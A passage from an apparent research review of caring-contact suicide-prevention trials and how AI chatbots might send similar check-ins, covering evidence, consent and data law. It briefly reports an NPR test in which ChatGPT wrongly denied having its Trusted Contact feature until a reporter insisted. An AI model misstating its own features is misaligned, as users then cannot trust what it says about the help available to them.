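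The reduction was almost the same in first-time patients, who received only the card, as in patients who also qualified for calls and postcards (hazard ratios 0.63 and 0.61). This looks suspicious because we would expect the same pattern if people who agree to join do better whatever they receive. The card may also be as useful as everything else combined, which would fit the ALGOS results.

The result also depends on how the researchers treated the first day. A transfer between wards can look in the records like a new admission after another attempt, so Gallien and colleagues ignored any attempt recorded within a day of joining. In their totals that seem to include these cases, 17.9% of VigilanS patients and 21.7% of the others attempted suicide again or died by suicide. The rule apparently removed about 500 cases from the programme group but only 200 from the comparison group.

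Most of these cases were probably transfers, in which case the researchers were right to drop them. If they were real attempts, the relative reduction would be about 17%, the same as in ALGOS at 13 months. Gallien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much the rule affected the result.

In VigilanS, the French programme, the rate of first reattempts fell by 38% and the total number of new attempts fell by 24%. Because the fall in first reattempts was larger, this result, unlike Newcastle's, cannot be due to a few frequent repeaters.

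### Follow-up calls in Taiwan

In Taiwan's programme, hospitals report self-harm to a national register, and aftercare workers then contact the patients, mostly by phone. They assess the risk of suicide, offer support and refer people to services. Under the official guideline, workers should make the first contact within three days and at least two contacts a month for three months.

Lin and colleagues followed 90,413 people whose first recorded episode took place between 2012 and 2016. About 60% received aftercare within 90 days. The median time to first contact was 12 days, much longer than the guideline allows. After adjustment, people who had contact with an aftercare worker died by suicide at a 20% lower rate (hazard ratio 0.80, interval 0.74 to 0.86). But they returned to hospital after self-harm at a 17% higher rate (1.17, interval 1.14 to 1.21).

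If aftercare caused both differences, contacting 1,000 people would prevent about three suicides in the first year, but about 25 more people would return to hospital after self-harm. These estimates use the one-year risks that Lin and colleagues cite, 1.6% for suicide and 16.3% for repeated self-harm.

The delay before the first call can bias the results, because everyone in the "called" group must have survived until the call. A person who dies on day 5, for example, cannot receive a call on day 12. Counting the days before the call as time in aftercare would make aftercare look protective even if it did nothing. Lin and colleagues avoided this by treating each person as uncontacted until the day of the first contact, and as contacted from then on.

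That method does not make the two groups alike. Aftercare workers reached 63% of women but 54% of men, and only 47% of people aged 65 or over. They were also less likely to reach people with schizophrenia or substance use disorders, and people who had used more dangerous methods. The people they reached were more likely to belong to groups in which self-harm is common but death by suicide is less common. Selection alone could therefore explain why the study found more repeated self-harm and fewer suicides.

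Lin and colleagues adjusted for all these traits, as well as for income, education and recent hospital stays. The adjustment weakened both results, from 1.24 to 1.17 for self-harm and from 0.72 to 0.80 for suicide. Adjusting with better data might have weakened them further. An analysis using propensity scores gave similar results, but it relied on the same recorded traits and could not correct for anything missing from the records. For example, nobody recorded whether an uncontacted person had refused help or changed their phone number.

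The researchers suggest that aftercare made people more willing to go to hospital in a crisis, so more of their self-harm would be recorded and fewer of them would die. In earlier research, patients said that trust in their aftercare worker had encouraged them to seek help. The WHO trial gives this idea some support, because it was randomised and also found fewer suicides but no drop in attempts.

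The suicide result was stronger for young people, the group most relevant to chatbots. Those aged 10 to 24 who received aftercare died by suicide at a 36% lower rate (interval 14% to 52%). However, trained workers made these calls and could refer the young people to services.

In the two national studies, repeated attempts fell by 38% in France and rose by 17% in Taiwan. Differences between the comparison groups may explain much of this. The French group came from hospitals without the programme and included people who would gladly have joined. The Taiwanese group consisted largely of people who had refused aftercare or whom nobody could reach. Such people may be less likely to return to the same hospitals after harming themselves, which would make aftercare look worse at preventing repeated attempts.

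A phased rollout could avoid both problems if researchers randomly chose which regions started first and counted every patient, including those who declined. VigilanS grew from six centres to 32 between 2018 and 2023, slowly enough for such a comparison. An AI company that introduced check-ins gradually could do the same with its users.

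## Whether the message needs a person behind it

If kind messages can prevent suicide attempts, whether they need to come from a person depends on how they work. Researchers have mostly guessed at the explanation. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* found that 16 of the 20 papers it reviewed proposed one, but few of the trials had measured anything that could test it. Some teams may also have chosen their explanation after seeing their results.

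In nine of the papers, researchers suggest that contact makes recipients feel remembered. Motto and Bostrom wrote of "being joined to something meaningful outside oneself". In eight papers, they suggest that contact teaches people what help exists and how to get it. The second idea covers both reminding people that a crisis line exists and giving them a practical way back into care, such as a letter writer who can arrange an appointment.

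| How a message might help | What should make a difference | Prediction for software |
|---|---|---|
| The reader feels remembered | Who sent it and how personal it sounds | Works less well once the reader knows that nobody wrote it |
| The reader is reminded that help exists | Good timing and correct phone numbers | Works as well as a letter |
| The reader finds it easier to return to care | Someone who answers and can arrange care | Works only with a service behind it |

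In a pilot trial in Manchester, people who received letters, phone calls and a leaflet returned to hospital after self-harm significantly more often than the control group. The researchers, like a team in Taiwan, suggested that contact had made people more willing to seek help. But that explanation could be used to defend almost any failed trial, so it needs separate evidence, such as fewer deaths or less severe injuries.

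### Letters from strangers

The largest test of whether the sender matters took place at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) studied veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line between June 2020 and June 2021. The department posted them nine cards over a year in colourful greeting-card envelopes, each with a list of places to find help. The researchers randomly assigned each veteran to receive cards from either a clinician, with the title "Dr.", or a fellow veteran. Both senders worked with the crisis line, but the recipients had never met them.

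The main analysis covered 94,310 people. Within a year, 7.4% of those who got cards from a fellow veteran attempted suicide, compared with 7.6% of those who got them from a clinician. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 percentage points in the clinician's favour to 0.5 points in the veteran's. Deaths and health care use were also almost the same in both groups.

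This does not show that cards signed by a computer would have had the same effect, because both senders were people and both were strangers. And if the cards had no effect, changing who signed them could not have changed the result.

The cards may well have done nothing to prevent suicide attempts. Reger and colleagues also compared 87,926 people who were sent cards with 139,576 similar callers who were not, mostly because they had called before the programme began or had not given enough details to be identified. Of those sent cards, 7.7% attempted suicide, compared with 7.8% of the others (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 0.95 to 1.09). If the groups were otherwise alike, that interval rules out a reduction of more than about 5%. The Tehran postcards and the military texts seemed to achieve far larger reductions.

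However, this second comparison was not randomized, and the pandemic began a few months before the first cards went out. The researchers had planned a stronger method for separating the effect of the cards from that of the pandemic, but dropped it because the data did not fit its assumptions.

The same comparison seems to support the idea that the cards offer a way back into care. After adjustment, veterans who were sent cards started outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate, and MDedge's *What effect can caring message intervention have* reports that a later analysis found more use of such care even among veterans without signs of high psychiatric risk. Before adjustment, however, a smaller share of the card group used outpatient mental health care within a year (70.9%, compared with 75.1% of the others). Fewer people in the card group had used it in the year before they called,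 so some adjustment was necessary. But because adjustment reversed the result, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for the right things.

As Reger and colleagues point out, extra contact with clinicians could also have hidden a benefit by putting more suicide attempts on record.

They also suggest that the cards may have had less effect because they came from strangers, whereas patients in earlier trials knew the sender. That fits the San Francisco trial, in which each writer had spent hours interviewing the patient. It fits the Sydney trial less well, because recipients there knew that the texts were automated, yet the results were similar to those of the Newcastle postcards. Neither of those trials is strong enough to establish whether knowing the sender matters.

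The veterans' cards were close to automated messages in that nobody can have written about 850,000 cards (nine each for 94,310 people) with a particular veteran in mind. Many veterans could not remember who had sent the cards, though they described in detail how the cards had made them feel. Feeling remembered by an institution may be enough for a card to matter to someone, but if the comparison with other callers is fair, that feeling did not reduce suicide attempts.

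### Warm words and bare links

A small trial in Toronto comes closer to separating the effect of a kind message from that of a plain reminder. *Caring Contacts to Reduce Psychiatric Morbidity Following Hospitalization During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Holman, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022) randomized 100 people leaving a psychiatric ward. Both groups received three messages, on days 4, 21 and 56, and nearly everyone chose email. All the messages contained emergency contacts and a link to a symptom questionnaire, but only one group's messages also contained words of hope and support.

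Symptoms of depression and anxiety got worse in both groups after patients left hospital, and the groups did not differ significantly at any point. Holman and colleagues highlight day 4, when suicidal thoughts had worsened 72.6% less in the group that received kind words. The percentage makes a tiny difference look large. On a scale from 1 to 4, patients' average rating of these thoughts had risen by about 0.07 points in that group and 0.19 in the other. By day 56, both averages had risen by about 0.2.

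The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers could not recruit the 150 participants they wanted because of the pandemic, and they did not count suicide attempts. The control group got a list of phone numbers, but the hospital also asked these patients three times how they were feeling, and staff phoned those who did not answer the first questionnaire. Both groups were therefore checked on, the control group in a less friendly way.

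The French crisis card probably still provides the best evidence for a plain reminder, although there are doubts about that result and hospital staff handed out the card in person.

### What recipients say about the messages

People who receive these messages usually like them. In the Ohio hospital programme that Thomas and colleagues described, the last automated text linked to a four-question survey. Of the teenagers who answered, 83% said the texts made them feel moderately to very hopeful, 88% felt supported, and 86% would have liked to keep receiving them.

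Only 264 of the 1,792 teenagers who completed the programme, about 15%, answered the survey. If none of the others felt supported, the figure for the whole group is only 13%. The true figure is probably between that and the figure for those who answered, but teenagers who found the texts hollow had little reason to follow the link in the eighth one. Anyone who had stopped the messages earlier never saw the survey.

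Without a comparison group, even a survey that everyone answered could not show that the texts prevented suicide attempts. People can also like a message without being protected by it. In *Qualitative Evaluation of a Caring Letters Suicide Prevention Intervention*, Landes, Abraham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 of the veterans who had been sent cards. The veterans described feeling appreciated, cared for and connected, and some said the cards had made them more likely to seek care. Motto had hoped for these effects, but the programme had no visible effect on suicide attempts.

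Readers of a survey can also mistake an effect for a cause. In Tehran, people who did not believe that the postcards helped prevent suicide were almost twice as likely to report suicidal thoughts as people who believed it at least a little. Believing in the postcards may have protected people, but people who are feeling better also tend to think more kindly of whatever they have been sent.

### An online offer that may have done harm

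A large American trial casts doubt on the usual defence of check-ins, that they are harmless because they are cheap and anyone can ignore them. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of online outreach in four health systems. One of the researchers, Ursula Whiteside, has since urged chatbot companies to learn from caring contacts.

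The researchers searched medical records for outpatients who had reported, on a routine depression questionnaire, thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days. They then randomized 18,882 of these people without asking them first. An AI company that checked in by default would likewise notice a sign of risk in data it already held and write to someone who had not asked to hear from it.

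In *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, Simon and Shortreed (2021) describe a study in which one group continued with usual care and was never told about the research. Everyone else was due to receive a message through the health system's website that expressed concern and offered a service. If someone did not reply within three days, staff sent a reminder or phoned. Staff repeated the invitation four and eight weeks later, then stopped.

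In the first service, care management, a care manager wrote regularly for up to a year, assessed the person's suicide risk, recommended follow-up care and informed the person's usual clinicians. The second was an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that normally combines individual and group sessions. Short videos taught mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action" (acting against the urge that an emotion brings). A coach sent encouragement after each visit to the site and reminders to people who stayed away.

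| | Usual care | Care management | Online skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond nine months | | 17% | 2% |
| Self-harm within 18 months, including deaths | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Hazard ratio for self-harm (97.5% interval) | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio for death or hospital stay | | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
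| Hazard ratio, broader definition of self-harm | | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

The percentages are a little higher than those calculated from the raw counts, presumably because they allow for people who left the health systems early. The intervals are wider than the usual 95% intervals because the researchers made two main comparisons.

Care management made no clear difference. People offered the online course harmed themselves at a 29% higher rate than people offered nothing, or about one extra person for every 120 offered it. This could be due to chance, because the confidence interval starts just above 1 and the results were not significant under the other two definitions of self-harm. But all three estimates for the course point towards harm, and nothing in the trial suggests a benefit.

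Simon and Shortreed considered whether the course had only made self-harm more visible, as the Manchester researchers had suggested about their letters. If it had, the excess should shrink among injuries serious enough to cause death or a hospital stay, because people have less choice about seeking care for those. The excess did not shrink, although the confidence interval is wide. People offered the course also used other mental health services about as much as everyone else, so they had not replaced other treatment with the video course.

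The researchers' suggested explanation, reported in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, is that some patients felt let down by so little help and became discouraged. If someone who has wanted to die for weeks finally accepts help and finds that it is a breathing exercise, they may conclude that nothing better is available.

NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) gives some support for this. In both programmes, people who actively declined had the lowest risk of self-harm, and people who started but stopped within three months had the highest. This pattern proves little on its own, because people who dropped out may already have been getting worse.

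But people dropped out of the two programmes at very different rates. About 1,650 people in the skills group took part and then stopped within three months, compared with about 315 in the care management group. If early disappointment does harm, we would expect to see more harm in the skills group, and there was more. To account for the whole excess, though, disappointment would have had to double the risk of those 1,650 people, assuming their risk would otherwise have been average.

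In an editorial described in Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley, one of the two psychologists who developed the safety plan, and the psychiatrist Lisa Dixon suggested that the problem may have been how the programmes were delivered, not the therapies they came from. This is reasonable, since full dialectical behaviour therapy has reduced repeated self-harm among volunteers. But an AI company's check-in would also be brief, online and offered to everybody, so it could fail for the same reason.

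Unlike caring contacts, the trial's messages asked the reader to do something. The first expressed concern but also asked them to sign up for something, and the later ones asked them to practise. Motto's letters asked for nothing, so recipients had no task to fail at. The result is therefore a stronger warning against a chatbot that writes "Would you like to try a breathing exercise?" than against one that writes "I hope today is a bit easier." Everyone in the trial also had access to specialist mental health care, according to SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022), but many chatbot users do not.

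In both programmes, care managers and coaches wrote the messages and could answer patients, so a human sender was not enough to make online outreach work. Gregory Simon blames the lack of immediate feedback, which left staff unable to tell how a patient had taken a message. He thinks staff should stop contacting patients who find it unhelpful. A chatbot could ask straight away how a patient felt about a message, though a discouraged patient may not reply.

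The trial also shows how safety monitoring can mislead. An ethics board had ruled that the interim safety checks could not use the records of people who declined the offer. The last check showed a sign of increased harm, which fell below the alarm threshold once the researchers included those people. Decliners were at low risk, so leaving them out had made the programmes look worse. An AI company that compared users who accepted check-ins with all other users could make a similar mistake, making its check-ins look better or worse than they are.

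### The same words from a machine

None of these trials used messages written by an AI system. Experiments on how people react to AI support test the effect of the sender more directly, because researchers can show two people the same message and name a different author to each.

Readers generally prefer a human author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people. According to the Hebrew University, where Rubin and Perry work, participants rated AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. Even suspecting that AI had helped the person lowered their ratings. The gap came mainly from messages that shared the reader's feelings or expressed care, which are the main functions of a caring contact.

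*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a modest effect. The same advice scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI. This puts the average rating for the "human" version above about 61% of the ratings for the "AI" version. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no more empathetic than advice labelled as AI alone. If this applies to check-ins, telling patients that a clinician approved an AI-written message would do little to make it seem warmer.

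AI can make up for not being a person by writing better replies. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people in that research felt equally heard by AI and humans when every reply was accurately labeled.

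An AI system probably gets its advantage from responding closely to what somebody has just written. A check-in may not share that advantage. It is two or three general sentences sent when the person hasn't written anything, so there is less to respond to. Its value may also lie in the thought that someone remembered, which the label "AI" removes. A practical message, such as a reminder of the plan the user made last week, would probably lose less of its value by coming from an AI.

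A separate problem is that people tend to prefer empathy from a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference, and Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. But people at risk who confide in a chatbot have already chosen an AI, at least for that conversation, so these averages may not describe them.

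Some recent experiments have found advantages to support from AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, studied 3,341 employed Americans who received support after a rude remark or similar slight, real or imagined. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved how they felt. They also expected so little empathy from AI that it often surpassed their expectations. Fear of judgement is a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts, so reducing that fear could matter a great deal when checking in on people at risk.

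Raveendhran and Foulk say they cannot tell whether their findings extend to serious distress, and they measured feelings only immediately after the exchange. They add that people may expect more of AI as they get used to it, which would remove the pleasant surprise. The other experiments measured how people rated or felt about messages, and whether they chose AI or a human. None of the experiments shows whether a label changes what a suicidal person does in the following weeks.

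### Support from AI over days and weeks

Longer studies of AI support have mostly looked at loneliness and well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews research on chatbots built for continuing relationships, including some of De Freitas's own. In one set of experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week, each day's use relieved loneliness again, but the relief did not build up from day to day.

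Another study found that texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. Of these studies, it comes closest to testing whether a regular message needs a person behind it. But the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the study is a poor test of whether software can make people feel remembered.

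De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which college students who used an AI companion designed for wellness reported better well-being than students who were not given it. They felt more connected to their university too, which is some evidence that such a tool doesn't always draw people away from others. Because the comparison group received no app, the study cannot show whether the AI itself helped or any daily attention would have done the same.

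The only figure on suicide in the review comes from a survey in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped prevent them from taking their own life. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but as evidence of prevention they have the same weakness as the Ohio survey. There was no comparison group, and users who died by suicide could not answer.

A better trial would randomly assign people at risk to no message, a plain list of contacts, a caring message openly labelled as automated, or the same message from a named person who reads the replies. The St. Luke's trial of one-way and two-way texts covers part of this comparison. Comparing senders would require a very large trial, since even the veterans' trial, with more than 94,000 people, was large enough to detect only a relative difference in attempts of about 11% or more.

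## Consent to being contacted

Jerome Motto wrote to people who had refused or stopped treatment, and it is unclear whether any of them knew they might receive letters. Motto and Bostrom report that staff explained their interest in the patient's difficulties, promised to keep identifying details out of the data and said that the patient could decline to take part. Their description of this spoken consent procedure doesn't mention letters.

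Someone who refuses therapy may still want a letter, and some people realize this only after one arrives. One of Motto's patients wrote, "After I threw the last letter out I wished I hadn't," and was glad to get the next. If Motto had first asked everyone whether they wanted five years of letters, this patient might have said no, but Motto would also have avoided writing to people who didn't want the letters. Some later teams did ask, but they asked only half of the people in their trials.

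### Randomizing first and asking later

The Newcastle postcard trial and the Sydney text trial both used a Zelen design, in which researchers randomize people before seeking their consent. *Zelen's design* (Sedgwick and Sokol, 2012) explains the method with the Newcastle trial as an example.

In Newcastle, the doctor on duty checked that a patient was eligible, and a handheld computer then showed the patient's group. The doctor did not mention the trial to patients in the control group, who got usual care, and the researchers later checked hospital records for their return visits. The doctor described the postcards to patients in the postcard group and asked for written consent. Those who refused got usual care but were still counted in the postcard group.

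In *The ACCESS study a Zelen randomised controlled trial of a treatment package*, Hatcher, Sharon and colleagues (2011) give three reasons for randomising patients before seeking their consent in a New Zealand trial that combined postcards with therapy and other support. First, an ordinary trial asks people to let chance decide their treatment, which is hard to explain to someone in an emergency department who is in crisis and often physically unwell. In a Zelen trial, patients only have to accept or decline the help they are offered. Second, people who agree to ordinary trials may differ from those who don't. Third, people who hope for the new treatment but don't get it may become demoralized and report feeling worse, which would make the treatment look better than it is. *Te Ira Tangata*, a sister trial with Māori patients, used the same design for the same reasons.

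Both New Zealand trials used a version called double consent, in which researchers ask both groups for consent after randomizing them. In the ACCESS trial, clinicians outside the study were also to give patients a card about the trial beforehand, so that patients could decline to be approached by researchers.

Sedgwick and Sokol report the usual view that a Zelen design is unethical for most trials of treatments, because it puts people in a study without their knowledge and doesn't tell the control group about a treatment that might help them. In its defence, they point out that nobody gets a new treatment without agreeing to it, and that the control group gets the care it would have had anyway. Asking for consent can also do harm, because describing the postcards to everyone raises the hopes of vulnerable people and then disappoints the half who don't receive them.

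This defence is convincing about the care people receive but less so about their data. Under the Sydney protocol, *SMS SOS* (Stevens, Hammond and colleagues, 2019), staff recorded the names, birth dates and phone numbers of control patients without telling them about the study. A hospital keeps most of these records anyway, but an AI company that copied the design would have to label users as suicidal and find out what happened to them without telling them.

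Consent also affects which people a trial's result applies to. The Newcastle team counted people who refused, so its result estimates what happens when a hospital offers postcards to everyone. If a fifth of people refuse, and the cards prevent 10 episodes for every 100 people who get them, the trial will show a reduction of 8 per 100 people offered them. The SPRING trial of one-way and two-way texts excludes anyone unwilling to consent, according to Veeva's *Comparing suicide prevention interventions to guide follow up care*, so it will show how texts work for volunteers. Those assigned to one-way texts sign to confirm they understand that the system will block their replies, according to the trial's listing on the site Power.

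None of these three trials tested sending messages without consent. Apart from 20 people who received postcards by mistake, everyone who got messages in Newcastle or Sydney had agreed to receive them. The evidence on unrequested contact is less encouraging, and comes mainly from Motto's letters, the veterans' cards and the American trial of online outreach, which may have done harm.

### How many people object

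| Programme | Asked about the messages first? | Refused or stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco letters | Apparently not | 11 of 389 (2.8%) stopped them |
| Newcastle postcards | Yes | 76 of 378 (20.1%) refused |
| Sydney texts | Yes | About 13% refused (estimate) |
| Veterans' cards | No | 70 of 94,310 (0.07%) stopped them |

The Sydney figure is based on the assumption that the two groups started out equal in size and that the text group ended up with 58 fewer people because those people refused.

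One in five people in Newcastle refused postcards when a doctor asked, but fewer than one in 1,000 veterans opted out of cards sent without asking them first. Reger and colleagues did not need the veterans' consent because the department classed the evaluation as something other than research. Perhaps most people who would refuse beforehand don't mind the messages once they see them. But opting out also took effort. Reger and colleagues explain that a veteran had to phone a number printed on the card, and someone who dislikes a card can more easily throw it away. In Sydney, participants could not reply to the texts and had to contact a hospital coordinator to withdraw. Low opt-out rates are therefore weak evidence that people welcome messages. An AI company should count users who mute notifications or delete the app after a check-in, as well as those who opt out.

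Surveys and interviews suggest that few recipients feel intruded upon, but the samples are tiny. *Adapting Caring Contacts for Veterans* describes a pilot in an emergency department in which nobody asked for the cards to stop and four people phoned, all to say thank you. None of the eight veterans who answered a survey found the cards intrusive, though two felt they had received too many. If 30% of all recipients found the cards intrusive, a random sample of eight would still include no such recipient about one time in 17.

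In *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*, a study in Auckland, Ng, Diamond and Ang (2024) asked 17 peer support workers to improve a series of texts for people who had attempted suicide. Most of the workers had direct experience of suicidal behaviour, either their own or a relative's. They warned that a text could arrive at work or among friends and remind someone of an attempt they wanted to move on from. One disliked an early message expressing hope that the reader's day was going well, because it sounded too happy for someone just out of hospital. The group wanted recipients to know who was writing and from where, how often texts would come, what would happen if they replied, and how to stop the texts.

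*Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour* (Ng, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) describes sending caring texts to people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt. Nine people agreed to receive them, at a department that had seen more than 600 people with suicidal behaviour in 2023, and seven gave interviews. One called the texts "not too intrusive", and participants liked being free not to reply. Asking permission protects people, but it also makes objections harder to study. Anyone who disliked the idea of such texts had little reason to sign up, and unhappy recipients could drop out three months later, when participants had to consent again to be interviewed.

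### What is different about a chatbot

A patient treated for self-harm knows why a hospital might write, and staff can explain the messages before the patient goes home. A chatbot user may have mentioned wanting to die while asking for help with a job application. The company infers the risk from a private conversation, and the user may not realize this until a notification appears. A user who was writing a novel could also get a notification because the software misclassified a character's words as the user's own.

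A phone notification, unlike the discreet envelopes used in Christchurch, may also show its message to the wrong person. After the peer workers' changes, the first Auckland text opened with the sender's name and location and continued "I was just wondering how you were going after yesterday". The recipient can see who is writing, as the workers wanted, but if the text appears on a locked phone, a partner or colleague could also learn that something happened yesterday. A notification that reads "You have a new message" is more discreet, but the user has to open the app to see anything kind. The user should choose which kind of notification to receive, because only the user knows who else might see the phone.

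### Rules on health data and unsolicited messages

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless a specific exception applies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this kind of protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a company could not easily avoid the rule by calling its suicide risk score a guess.

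Explicit consent for a stated purpose is the exception that best fits a check-in. General acceptance of the terms of service would not be enough. Another exception allows a company to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That might cover an emergency, but it hardly covers a message the next day to someone the company could have asked for consent.

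The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires prior consent for electronic marketing messages, with an exception for businesses that write to existing customers about similar products. A message expressing concern probably doesn't count as marketing, but it probably would if it also promoted a paid feature.

The United States has no single privacy law that covers all health data. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. Health researchers therefore often choose software that complies with it. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* describes a trial that used such software. A company that offers a general chatbot directly to consumers usually falls outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission can still act if the company misleads people about their data, as it did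 in 2023 against the online therapy company BetterHelp.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers inferences about mental health and requires a company to get consent before collecting or processing such data, unless doing so is necessary to provide a service the consumer requested. A user who asked for help with a job application did not request a check-in, so a company would be wise to get consent first.

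US rules on contacting users depend on the channel. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires prior consent for calls to mobile phones that use an artificial voice, and the federal regulator confirmed in 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. The act also restricts texts sent with automatic dialling equipment, but the Supreme Court defined such equipment narrowly in 2021, so a text to one chosen user may fall outside that rule. Calls for emergency purposes are exempt, though a routine message a month after a crisis probably would not count as an emergency. Commercial email needs no prior consent but must offer a way to opt out.

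Congress passed these messaging laws before smartphone apps existed. The main control on app notifications is the permission the phone requests. But someone who allowed notifications to find out when a task was finished has not agreed to messages about suicide. For minors, New York's ban on unprompted emotional content would also apply.

### When to ask

Check-ins that are on unless the user opts out would reach the most people, but they would be hard to reconcile with EU law, and the evidence that unrequested contact helps is poor. A company could instead ask users for consent during a conversation about suicide, or in advance while they are well.

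The trials give some support to asking for consent during a crisis. About 80% of the Newcastle patients agreed to receive postcards when a doctor asked them in hospital after they had poisoned themselves. A chatbot could end a conversation about suicide by asking "Would you like me to check in tomorrow?", which is as simple as the question in a Zelen trial. But some patients may have said yes to the doctor out of politeness, and a user who closes the app before the conversation ends will never see the question.

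If users consent in advance, they don't have to decide while in distress. Ursula Whiteside told NPR that she found ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature fairly easy to set up, but that it might have been harder if she were very upset. Participants in her focus groups also preferred to name someone in advance. They came from peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt, so they may be keener on planning ahead than most users. They were also discussing contact with a friend, not messages from a chatbot.

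Holly Wilcox advises offering Trusted Contact to everyone before any emergency, and that approach would suit check-ins too. If every user sees the same question, seeing it doesn't imply that the company thinks a particular user is suicidal.

A test that NPR published in September 2026 suggests that ChatGPT does not yet work this way. Megan Lim, a producer who had never used ChatGPT, installed the app and created an account. The app had her choose a voice but never mentioned Trusted Contact. When Lim asked about the feature, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, insisted that it was part of ChatGPT. Neither Chatterjee, who already used ChatGPT, nor her editor had ever been told about it.

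This was a single sign-up, and the conversation was by voice, where OpenAI says the feature isn't available yet. The use of voice may explain the wrong answer, but not why the feature was missing from sign-up. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact when someone typing seems suicidal and in significant distress, which is the reverse of what Wilcox advised. The company also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

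An invented example shows how much the timing of the request could matter. Suppose 1,000 users have a conversation about suicide, and 5% of them had already turned on check-ins in the settings. Of the other 950, half leave before the chatbot can ask, and 80% of the rest accept. Check-ins then reach 430 people, 50 through the settings and 380 through the question. If the company had instead asked everyone at set-up and 30% had agreed, asking the others during the conversation, with the same rates of leaving and accepting, would bring the total to 580. Requiring consent would still leave 420 people without a check-in.

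### What a user could be asked at set-up

Suppose Dana, an adult who had a suicidal crisis two years ago and is now well, installs a chatbot to help with job applications. During set-up, every adult user sees a short explanation that the chatbot can send automated messages after a difficult conversation, and can choose "yes", "no" or "ask me later". Dana chooses "yes" and makes five decisions.

| Decision | Dana's choice |
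|---|---|
| Trigger | A chat in which I say I want to die, but not one in which I only sound sad |
| Wording | "Thinking of you, Dana. No need to reply." |
| Frequency | The next day, then after one, two and four weeks |
| Channel | A phone notification with the text hidden, and no email because I share a computer |
| How to stop | A button in every message, or telling the chatbot in any words |

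The trigger for a check-in is the hardest part to get right, because software will sometimes misread what Dana writes. If she doesn't trust its judgement, she could have the chatbot ask at the end of each such conversation whether she wants a check-in, or have it check in on a fixed schedule regardless of what she writes.

People disagree about what the messages should say. The Auckland peer workers wanted every text to mention a support line. Steinberg, Amini and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with 15 people in Toronto for *Implementation of caring contacts using patient feedback to reduce suicide-related outcomes*, and some participants found repeated crisis numbers impersonal. One wanted a message asking about a pet, and another wanted a reminder to use their safety plan. Dana could write her own message, with or without a crisis number, and see how it would look on her phone before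 she agrees to it.

People agreed more about timing. Several people in Toronto wanted the first message sooner than the hospital's usual four days, and one wanted it within 24 hours. The Auckland workers thought a text the day after an attempt, followed by six more over three months, was about right. Neither study tested whether one schedule prevents more harm than another, so Dana's preference is as good a guide as any.

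Stopping the messages should be as easy as starting them, as the GDPR requires for withdrawing consent. *Effectiveness of the YourCall™ text message intervention to reduce harmful drinking* describes a New Zealand trial in which software stopped the texts when it recognized a request to do so. A staff member also checked the replies each day for requests the software had missed. A chatbot should be able to recognize "leave me alone" without staff help, but the company would still need to check that it does.

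Dana might also change her mind during a crisis. If she does, the chatbot should stop the check-ins at once, and offer to turn them back on only when she next opens the settings herself. One could argue that it should follow the choice she made while well, since the point of advance consent is that people judge better when they are well. But Dana agreed to receive kind messages, not to receive them against her will, and she may stop confiding in a chatbot that ignores her refusal.

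## Dependence and messages sent to keep users engaged

Dana's schedule of four messages in four weeks would be frequent for a caring contact. Motto's patients got about five letters a year on average, and even the Idaho text programmes send only 25 messages. An app that wrote every day would send 365 a year. The company would also want users to respond by opening the app, because it gains little from a notification if they don't.

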